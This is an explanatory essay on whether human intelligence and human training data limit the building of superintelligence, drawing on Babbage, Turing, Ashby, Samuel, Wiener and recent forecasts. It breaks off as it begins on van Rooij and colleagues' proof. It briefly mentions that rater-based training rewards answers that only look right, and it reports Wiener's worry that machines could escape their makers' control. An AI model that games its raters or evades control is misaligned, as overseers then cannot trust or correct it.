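# Garbage in, garbage out: does human understanding limit our ability to build superintelligence?

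## What does the argument claim?

A common argument against the possibility of superintelligent machines is that people have limited intelligence and their books, articles and web pages are full of mistakes, so any AI system they design and train on that writing will have the same limits and faults. People often summarize this argument as "garbage in, garbage out", a saying from computing which means that a computation on bad inputs gives bad outputs.

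The idea is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in nineteenth-century England, recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" He said he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question. But he also wrote that his planned Analytical Engine could be built so that somebody could stop it partway, turn its number wheels to any digits, and still find the next calculation perfectly true. Babbage thought this useless, since a locked case would keep meddlers out anyway. Still, it is an early example of a machine that could recover from wrong figures, provided it had already received the question.

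The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" dates from the 1950s. The earliest printed use given in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from The Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. William D. Mellin, an Army programmer, explained there that a sloppily programmed problem gives a wrong answer and that the machine cannot correct it because "It can't think for itself." Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* had already reported the same article, found through a search of newspaper databases. Until then, a 1963 wire report had been taken for the first printed use. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, gives another early use, a consultant's remark in a 1959 business journal. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor who often gets the credit, believed he had coined the phrase in 1958 or 1959 but was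 not sure.

People had different kinds of garbage in mind from the start. Babbage's questioners were thinking of wrong figures, and Mellin was thinking of a badly written program. By July 1961, a vice-admiral had placed the fault with the people using the system. *GIGO (1961)* quotes the remark from the Los Angeles Times: "The system is only as good as the men who operate it." The argument about AI combines all three ideas.

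The saying also does not distinguish errors in the data from gaps in them. A multiplication table full of misprints is a poor basis for learning calculus, but so is a flawless one, because it contains no calculus. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, says data can fall short in quality, when they show a skill done badly, or in coverage, when they do not show the skill at all. The saying is about quality, but much of the case against superintelligence is about coverage, because even perfectly accurate human writing contains only what humans have worked out so far.

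### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The argument has to be about general ability, because nobody disputes that people can build a machine that outdoes them at one thing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi.

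An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each step making the next easier. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its speed, as AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances which would have taken years take months or less. By this second definition, AI systems could improve their successors for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

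The singularity is the period of very rapid change that an intelligence explosion is supposed to bring. The term has a stricter sense in mathematics, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, explains through hyperbolic growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, and the quantity passes every finite bound by the end of the second year. No physical process does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before the singular point. They note that people now use "singularity" for any very fast take-off. Both sides therefore accept that there is a ceiling, but they disagree about whether it is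 near human ability.

### Four claims and three conclusions

The everyday argument contains at least four separate claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others:

- The designer claim: a maker cannot give a machine more intelligence than the maker has.
- The understanding claim: people must understand intelligence before they can build it, and they cannot understand it well enough.
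- The data claim: a system that learns from human work cannot surpass the people who produced that work.
- The checking claim: people cannot train or select for answers that they are unable to judge.

People who make this argument may draw conclusions of quite different strengths: that superintelligence is impossible, that progress will stop near the human level, or only that progress will slow down.

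Only the designer claim, that nothing can build something more intelligent than itself, directly implies that people cannot build superintelligence. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby was already answering this claim in the 1950s. The claim also rules out help from machines, because if people can build nothing more intelligent than themselves, and each machine can build nothing more intelligent than itself, no series of such steps can produce anything more intelligent than the people who began it. Because the claim is so strong, a single counterexample refutes it.

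The understanding claim depends heavily on what "cannot" means. If it means that humans can never understand how intelligence works, the claim implies that they will not build a superintelligence, but also that they will not build a machine with ordinary human ability, since they would not understand human intelligence either. That is more than most people who use the argument want to prove. If "cannot" means "cannot yet", the claim supports a delay of unknown length. No natural reading of the claim implies that progress will stop at the human level in particular.

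The data claim does give that result, but its weakness is that it covers only systems that learn from human work. To show that superintelligence is impossible, a defender must add that there is nothing else to learn from, or not enough. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, support part of this. They grant that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations, that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028, and that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. They list data among the possible bottlenecks and say the constraint varies by field.

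Forethought argues for the mildest conclusion, a slowdown. Its argument relies on a human-quality ceiling, which is the best training data that developers can get from human experts and their work. Below the ceiling, better data already exist, and developers have to find and copy them. Above it, people or AI systems have to construct better data from scratch, which is harder. But if this handicap lengthens every step of progress by about the same proportion, the steps still get shorter. With a handicap of 50%, for example, steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the handicap is even, which is based on reasoning about the process, without measurements. If good data became harder to construct with each step, the steps might stop shrinking. Forethought guesses that such effects would at most double the length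 of an intelligence explosion. It is less confident about the earlier stage, before AI systems match human researchers, and accepts that a shortage of data might delay that stage significantly.

According to the checking claim, human judgement sets the limit on what machines can achieve, but people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Almost anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, including people who could never have solved it. Under this claim, machines could go far beyond their makers at tasks where checking is this much easier than doing, but may stay close to the human level where judging takes roughly as much skill as doing, as with advice whose results take twenty years to appear. The claim therefore implies uneven progress, which is a less dramatic conclusion than that of the everyday argument, though arguably a more plausible one.

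### How people make a model

The force of these claims depends on what people contribute to an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that today's systems use deep learning, in which a model learns its abilities from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The model is a network of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights. People use their understanding to design the network and the rule for adjusting it, so the designer claim and the understanding claim apply to that design work. People understand this procedure better than the finished models, whose inner workings remain poorly understood. People also no longer do all of the engineering. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

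The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly human writing, and filter out some of the worst of it. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to more text. Human data matter most at this stage. The penalty depends on what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so where authors commonly make a certain mistake, the model scores best by predicting it.

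Next, developers train the model on expert examples. People write out good answers or record themselves doing a task well, and the model learns to reproduce this smaller, better collection by much the same method. The examples have become expensive. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed specialists. The data claim applies most literally at this stage, because the model is trained to reproduce the expert's own answer.

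In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task instead of copying an answer. Each attempt receives a score, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Sometimes the score comes from people, who compare answers and pick the better one. Because people are slow, developers usually train a second model to imitate their choices. The checking claim applies fully here, because an answer that looks right to the raters earns the same reward as one that is right. In other cases, the score is a verifiable reward, which comes from a reliable check such as a proof checker, a test suite for software or the result of a game. People still choose the problems and set up the check, but they don't need to know the solution.

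According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from giving models more computation when they are used. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress in mathematics and coding similarly, with models generating their own attempts and learning from whether those attempts succeed. They leave open how widely this works, since feedback in a field like biology may be slow, noisy or expensive. This shift makes the argument about human limits depend somewhat less on the data claim and more on the checking claim. The process still uses human data, because reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model and many of its exercises come from software that people built.

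### Smarter than whom?

"Smarter than humans" can mean smarter than one person, than the best expert in each field, or than humanity as a whole, and people who make the argument tend to switch between these meanings.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An older survey of specialists, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), set the bar at the best expert and asked when machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance of this within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in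 perhaps a tenth of the time.

The choice of standard changes what the data claim rules out. A model that equalled the best human in every field, but surpassed the best in none, would be consistent with the data claim in each field. No person has ever had that range, since nobody is the leading virologist, tax lawyer and algebraist at once. Such a model would not be a superintelligence in the sense of far exceeding the best humans, though Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a form of one. The designer claim similarly depends on who counts as "the maker", because thousands of people work at the companies that make the leading models. The claim sets a low ceiling if the maker is one engineer, but a ceiling far above any individual if the maker is the whole company and everything its staff have read.

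A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI commented that a system stuck at about human level would still look like a genius, because it would work far faster than a person and never tire. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of them. So even if each copy stopped at the human level, the copies together could achieve enormously more. That doesn't mean a million copies could find something that no single copy could ever have thought of. Chan and colleagues also warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's work and that some research is hard to divide up.

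The standard set by humanity as a whole also rises over time, because people with better instruments, textbooks and software can do more than their grandparents could. Genewein and colleagues take this to an absurd extreme, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. To rule this out, they allow their hypothetical teams of experts only the technology and cultural resources of 2010.

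## Can a designer build a machine more intelligent than the designer?

The best-known statement of the designer claim comes from Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do whatever people know how to order it to do. She was warning readers not to exaggerate the powers of one machine, but later writers turned her remark into a principle about all machines.

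The remark may mean that a machine only carries out the instructions people have given it, which is true of ordinary computer programs. It may also mean that a machine can only do what people already know how to do, but that doesn't follow from the first reading. Anyone can write the instruction "try every combination until the safe opens", and a machine that follows it will open a safe whose combination the writer never knew.

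Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, answered Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought she had no evidence that would lead her to expect more of a machine, but that this did not settle what later machines could do. One version of the objection is that machines never do anything really new. Turing doubted that people do either, since a person's original work may have grown out of what they were taught. Another version is that a machine can never surprise its makers. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do.

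Surprise is weak evidence of intelligence, since dice surprise people too. Turing's explanation of surprise matters more. He thought his opponents were assuming that a mind sees all of a fact's consequences as soon as it learns the fact, but nobody does. A person can know every rule of chess and still know almost nothing of what follows from them, so a designer can put the rules into a machine without putting in good play.

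Later in the same paper, Turing compared a mind that receives an idea to a pile of nuclear fuel that receives a neutron. The disturbance dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but keeps growing if the pile is larger. He asked whether anyone could make a "super-critical" machine, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that they could. He suggested building something like a child's mind and teaching it, and expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

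### Ashby's amplifier

Turing had given reasons to doubt that a machine cannot be more intelligent than its designer, but he had not explained in general how one could be. Ashby (1956) tried to do so in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He wanted a machine to solve problems too hard for any human mind, especially social and economic ones. He thought it pointless to wait for a genius to solve them, because intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He compared the problem to increasing physical power. The Romans might have considered breeding stronger slaves, he wrote, but the advance came when Watt turned to sources of power outside the human body. A modern workman could use a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That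 figure is rhetorical, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people and means nothing so far off the scale.

Ashby then introduced a critic who argues that because a designer makes the device, it can select only what the designer made it to select, so "it can do no more than he can." Ashby called this argument plausible and answered it in stages.

Ashby set aside the question of what intelligence really is and asked where the answers to problems come from. He argued that producing answers is easy, because any random process will eventually produce every one. A child who doodles might happen to write cos²x + sin²x = 1. The formula has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, it is one of 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air is read as a binary digit, they spell out that formula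 more than a hundred thousand times a second. This takes no mathematical ability, because the air produces false formulas just as readily. Training teaches the child not to write the false ones. In Ashby's words, "He becomes not more but less productive: he becomes selective." On this view, solving a problem means selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, and more intelligence means more power of selection.

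Ashby next turned to physical power. He imagined medieval engineers, who knew about levers and pulleys, saying that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Yet a single stoker can keep a whole factory running, because the coal he lifts into the furnace releases far more energy as it burns than he spends lifting it. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the amount in the second does not depend on the amount in the first.

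Ashby proposed to do the same with selection, which is called selection amplification. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve separates out the stones. The directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses hundreds of staff. Ashby measured selection in bits. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits, so picking one of two takes 1 bit. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a 1-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a choice of log₂50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The man's choice of Green determined which number the secretary would select, so a 1-bit choice fixed a 15.6-bit choice.

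The example is less convincing than it looks, because Ashby starts counting when only Brown and Green are left. Narrowing the directory from 50,000 names to those two was already a selection of about 14.6 bits, and choosing between them adds 1 bit, which makes the full 15.6. If the earlier narrowing is counted, the caller's own knowledge of plumbers supplied the entire selection and the secretary only looked up the chosen name, so a critic could fairly say that nothing was amplified.

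In Ashby's other example, which does not depend on a shortlist, a designer asks for a society that stays stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family on less than £500 a year. The designer can name these conditions without having any idea which arrangement of society would meet them. The machine would have to discover that arrangement, though Ashby had no machine that could do so.

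Ashby's actual machine was the homeostat, four electrical boxes that acted on one another, each with a needle. When the needles drifted from the centre, the device changed its own internal settings, trying random combinations from a stock of about 300,000 until the needles stayed put. If a bystander altered the connections, the device would still look for settings that worked, and Ashby had not foreseen which ones would. He also proved a short theorem that if such a machine settles at all, it settles in a state that meets the designer's condition. The theorem does not show that the machine will settle, and keeping four needles steady is not a problem beyond the human mind.

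### How long would the search take?

Ashby spent the second half of the paper on the objection that such a search would take too long. If an answer has 1,000 parts and each can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, more than any computer could try. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems fall between these extremes. The search is also shorter when small changes have small effects, because a few samples then show which way to go, and when the machine can test a quick model instead of the real thing. For example, Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime.

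His own chess estimate shows how easily such estimates go wrong. He calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side, with ten pieces a side and six moves for each piece. But he counted as if all ten pieces moved every turn, when a player moves only one. That leaves about 60 options a turn and 60⁴, or roughly 13 million, lines of play, which the machine could check in 13 seconds.

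The correction doesn't remove the general difficulty, because a whole game is far longer than that, and Ashby claimed only that the possibility of his method working was "still open". But he had shown that the critic's conclusion does not follow from the premise, because a machine that selects only in the way its designer set it up to select can still find things the designer could not have found. For this to work, the designer must be able to specify a test that right answers pass and wrong ones fail, and the possibilities must have enough structure for a search to finish. Past knowledge helps with the second requirement, as Ashby pointed out, so people with more understanding can build faster searchers.

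### Where the extra skill comes from

The stoker's extra power comes from coal. What plays the part of coal in a machine that outdoes its designer?

Ashby gave one answer in 1952 at a Macy conference, one of a series of New York meetings among the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. To keep the question hard, he set aside machines that win simply by calculating further ahead, and asked for one that could judge positions better than its designer could teach it to. He proposed letting a random source vary the machine's way of playing and keeping only the variations that won games.

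Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, two American engineers, objected to the random source. They argued that randomness adds no information about chess, and that a machine that tried the possibilities in a systematic order would do just as well.

Randomness can make a search more convenient, but it contains no knowledge of the answer. In 1950, Turing compared random and systematic search using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The answer is 81. A machine that counts up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while one that draws numbers at random and keeps no record of them needs about 149 tries on average. Random search has the advantages that it needs no such record and can't get stuck at the start in a long stretch of numbers with no solution.

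Yet Ashby's conclusion doesn't depend on the noise. A machine that tried strategies in alphabetical order could also outplay its designer, provided it could learn which strategies won. It would learn this from the results of its games, which the designer did not know in advance. Ashby is therefore right that a machine can surpass the person who built it, even though Bigelow and Wiesner are right about where the information comes from.

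Ashby's journal paper of the same year, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, asks whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. The argument from design, a famous argument for the existence of God, depends on the answer being no. Ashby answered yes, if the designer arranges for the machine to use information from its own experience. The true designer of such a machine is then the person together with the environment, since both have shaped what it does. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a 1981 collection of Ashby's work, summarises the paper.

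The claim that a machine can't be more intelligent than its designer is correct for some machines. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* describes a programmer who lists all the good chess moves by hand. A computer that relies on that list can be no better than the programmer. If it instead weighs more alternatives than the programmer could and remembers which ones succeeded, it can become better. Proven limits restrict how much information a computation can create without outside input, but a chess program can surpass its programmer within those limits, because good moves already follow from the rules and the difficulty is finding them.

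### The checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had spent years of his spare time teaching a computer to play checkers, ran the first serious test. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves and sometimes as many as twenty. It scored each position and assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. To calculate a score, it measured various features of the position, multiplied each by a weight and added the results. Besides the count of pieces, Samuel listed 38 features that he thought might matter. He did not say how much each one mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have. The program used 16 at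 a time and had to find the weights itself.

Samuel's checkers program could improve the weights in its scoring formula only if something showed that they were wrong, but that formula was its only measure of a position. Samuel got around this by using the formula twice. The program scored the current position directly, then looked several moves ahead, scored the positions there and worked backwards to a second score for the current one. The second score was usually more reliable because it took account of some of the consequences. If it was higher than the first, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour, and if it was lower, the program did the reverse. Over many moves, these adjustments brought the direct scores closer to the look-ahead scores.

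The program also played against itself, under the names Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after about three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a mediocre formula that small changes could not improve. In one early series of 28 games, the program replaced 29 features, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point.

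Samuel also tried a simpler method, in which the program just stored positions and their scores. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. He rated it a "better-than-average novice". Storing positions was not enough at that scale, and the program also needed some way to generalise from them.

Samuel still supplied much of what the program used to play. He fixed the rule that having more pieces is good, and he noted that with the sign reversed the program would only get better at giving its pieces away. He also supplied all 38 features and found no satisfactory way to have the program invent its own. Expert players seemed to use some ideas that he could not define well enough to program. His understanding therefore limited the machine, which could judge a position only in terms he had provided,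 but that limit was higher than his own skill. He knew roughly which things might matter in checkers, and the program learned how much each one mattered. Later systems such as AlphaZero used no hand-made features.

The program eventually played as well as a good county player, well above Samuel and well below the best. This refutes, for checkers, the claim that a machine can't be better than its designer. The critic argued that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, but that was as true of the checkers program as it would be of any other machine. A defender can still reply that the dispute is about general ability rather than one board game, but would need a new argument for the claim.

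### Wiener and Samuel disagree

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. As proof, he cited checkers programs such as Samuel's, which could beat the people who wrote them. People who had played the programs said they showed originality in their tactics and in how they judged positions, though Wiener granted that they were clumsy in the endgame.

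Wiener added that even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may need much longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it. His main worry was that a machine no more intelligent than its makers could therefore still get beyond their control.

Samuel had built the best evidence for Wiener's thesis, but he rejected it in a reply published in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages from the article. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

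Samuel's claim is consistent with his report a year earlier that a program could outplay its author, because he and Wiener were arguing about different things. Samuel meant that people supply a machine's goals and the rules for pursuing them, while Wiener meant that the machine's skill need not come from people. Both were true of the checkers program, which pursued an aim Samuel had chosen with a skill he lacked. Wiener's point is the one that matters for superintelligence, because a system could far exceed people in ability even if all its goals came from them.

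Samuel also argued that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do. Many philosophers and scientists would accept something close to the second option, at least in holding that brains are physical systems that follow physical laws. For them, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is also true of people, if "put in" includes genes, upbringing and experience, so it sets no special limit on machines.

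Wiener's and Samuel's views had once been closer. In 1952, Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is nearly the "garbage in, garbage out" argument. In draft comments on that paper, Samuel (1981) still agreed with it and called Wiener's later fears an obsession. But he also wrote that computers had taken over, or soon would, many tasks that people once thought belonged to man.

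### Evolution as a designer

A checkers program has one narrow skill. The obvious precedent for general intelligence is natural selection, which Ashby thought had the closest formal similarity to his amplifier. Random mutations altered animals' nervous systems, and the animals whose alterations helped them survive and breed left more descendants. Over hundreds of millions of years, this process produced human brains, though nothing in it understood intelligence or aimed at it. If a maker could never produce something more intelligent than itself, natural selection could not have produced intelligence.

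A defender may answer that the claim covers only intelligent designers, which excludes evolution. But it would be strange if intelligence made a designer less capable than a blind process, since people can also run a blind search and use what they know to steer it. The AI researcher François Chollet has objected that no human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, but past failure cannot show that it is impossible.

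Some people go further and argue that if evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should find it fairly easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom challenged this step in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Whether evolution produces such intelligence on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it did. The fact that it happened here is therefore little evidence of how likely it was. If the odds were extremely poor, engineers who imitated evolution might need luck on the same scale.

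How much this objection weakens the optimists' case depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. One school holds that a person should favour theories on which more observers exist, which supports the theory that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom also found evidence in other animals that is less open to the objection. Crows and octopuses can solve fairly complicated problems, and their ancestors split from ours long before any of them could. Human observers had to have clever ancestors, but they could have existed without clever octopuses, so the octopuses' abilities are some evidence that evolution reaches that level without extraordinary luck. They are much weaker evidence about the further step to human intelligence, which only one surviving lineage has taken.

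## Do people have to understand intelligence to build it?

Samuel could write a checkers program that beat him partly because he knew enough about checkers to list what might matter in a game. Nobody has such a list for intelligence in general. Defenders of the understanding claim think that people need something like it to build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that people are either very far from having it or will never get it.

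### The complexity brake

The best-known argument that the singularity is a long way off is "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who believed that technology improves exponentially and expected a singularity by about 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his forecast that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at today's rate.

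Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers are not enough, because somebody also has to write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and they thought each of these unlikely by 2045. Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. Understanding the brain gets harder as scientists make progress, because each advance uncovers more complexity to explain. They believed the same brake slows AI research.

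This argument is about when a singularity might occur. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves wrote that they supposed a singularity "might one day occur", though a very long time from now. Their argument is hard to assess because, as AI Impacts points out, we can't tell whether progress will reach a particular point by a particular year just from knowing that it is slow and has far to go. We would also need some measure of the speed and the distance, and Allen and Greaves offered neither.

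Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that they had confused the complexity of a finished brain with the complexity of its design. He had made the point before in *One Half an Argument*, an essay published by Edge. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information once the repetitions are removed, less than a word processor takes up. Describing the brain's some 100 trillion connections would, he estimated, take a million times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections, so it specifies processes that start from partly random wiring and organise it.

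But a short recipe may still be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 184 million different files of 23 million bytes, and hardly any of them would produce a brain. A short recipe can also be hard to understand. Biologists have had a nearly complete copy of the human genome since 2003 and still cannot work out from it how a person thinks. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and the brain it produces needs years of experience. Kurzweil's reply is more useful as a hint about how to build intelligence. If a fairly small set of instructions can start a process that builds something as complicated as a brain, an engineer might only have to get the process right.

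### Could the question be closed to human minds?

The physicist Emerson Pugh is often credited with the old saying that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. If this were true, Allen and Greaves's delay would be permanent.

The saying assumes that one brain has to hold the whole explanation, but teams build airliners even though no single engineer understands every part. It also assumes that the difficulty depends on how complicated a brain is compared with the brain studying it, and biology gives some reason to doubt that. Biologists published a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and they still have no simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it's unlikely that biologists have too few neurons to understand the worm. The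 worm is good evidence for the complexity brake, though, since it shows how little a wiring diagram explains.

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn stated this idea more carefully. He called a mind "closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that property, as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron. Human minds are also products of biology, so they may be closed to some properties too. McGinn's example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

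McGinn's idea of cognitive closure gives less support than it seems to for the claim that people must understand intelligence to build it. He was not writing about how to build intelligent machines, and he thought that the property people can't understand is a natural one that every human brain has. Closure limits what people can explain, but they can still bring about things they can't explain. Parents bring new minds into existence without any theory of how minds work, as evolution did before them.

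Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue on mathematical grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that no computer can ever have human intelligence. In their view, the human mind is a complex system, like an ecosystem or a city, where a great many parts affect one another and the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce what it does.

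*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people often create complex systems they cannot model, such as the internet and the global economy. A reader commented that this misses the point, because Landgrebe and Smith believe the limit would remain no matter how much people understood. According to the reader, they think a neural network works only where its training data resemble the situations it will face, and that human behaviour has no stable pattern from which anyone could draw a representative sample.

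The reader's version is harder to answer because it applies equally to a machine that learns by itself. But it demands more of machines than people can do themselves. A doctor treats patients without being able to reproduce how a human body works, and a general doesn't need a complete model of the war, only a better idea of what is coming than the opposing general has. The reader also suggested that an approximation of human intelligence might be enough to produce something more intelligent. The argument for a limit is stronger where nobody can predict well, as with the state of an economy in thirty years. A superintelligence might have little advantage over people there, but it could still far exceed them elsewhere.

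### Learning in place of understanding

The most common answer to the understanding claim is that machines can learn what people cannot explain. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made an influential case for this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs, such as what strong players know about chess or what linguists know about speech. This helped for a while and then held the programs back, and general methods of search and learning overtook them as computers became cheaper. The lesson was bitter because those researchers had hoped that their own understanding would make the programs succeed. Sutton concluded that people should build in the ability to discover things rather than their own discoveries.

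People who work on neural networks often say they grow them instead of designing them, because engineers write the training program and the training sets the weights. Farmers in Mexico similarly bred maize from a wild grass thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They only needed to recognise a better cob and plant its seeds.

Building a learner still takes some understanding, though Sutton's lesson is sometimes taken to mean that understanding is useless. Somebody had to work out how to adjust millions of weights at once, and which kinds of network learn well from text. Plant breeding also advanced faster once breeders knew some genetics. The history shows that people can understand *learning* well enough to build a good learner while knowing very little about how its finished abilities work.

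Allen and Greaves considered the possibility of building a mind from scratch, but thought AI research was too far from it and improving too slowly. Since then AI systems have learned to write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation on almost any subject, without the great acceleration in brain science that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Their forecast could still turn out to be right, since it is not 2045 yet, but probably for some reason other than our ignorance of the brain.

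### Copying a brain

Another proposal is whole brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) answered Allen by arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports a comparison Allen and Greaves made between brains and birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Similarly, a brain scan shows where the neurons are, but not how each one behaves.

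Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by understanding. A scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read, but he has to know which marks are letters and which are stains. Emulation would similarly require a good theory of neurons and their connections, but not a theory of thought. The roundworm suggests that even this smaller requirement is hard to meet. In 2024, scientists published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. A faithful copy would also be only as intelligent as the person scanned. Getting superintelligence this way would require running the copy much faster or finding changes that improve it, and finding those changes would take some of the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

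### A proof that learning cannot work

The claim that people must understand intelligence to build it is much weaker if learning can replace understanding. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to show that learning cannot do this. They claim to prove that training a machine on examples of human behaviour cannot, in practice, produce human-like intelligence.

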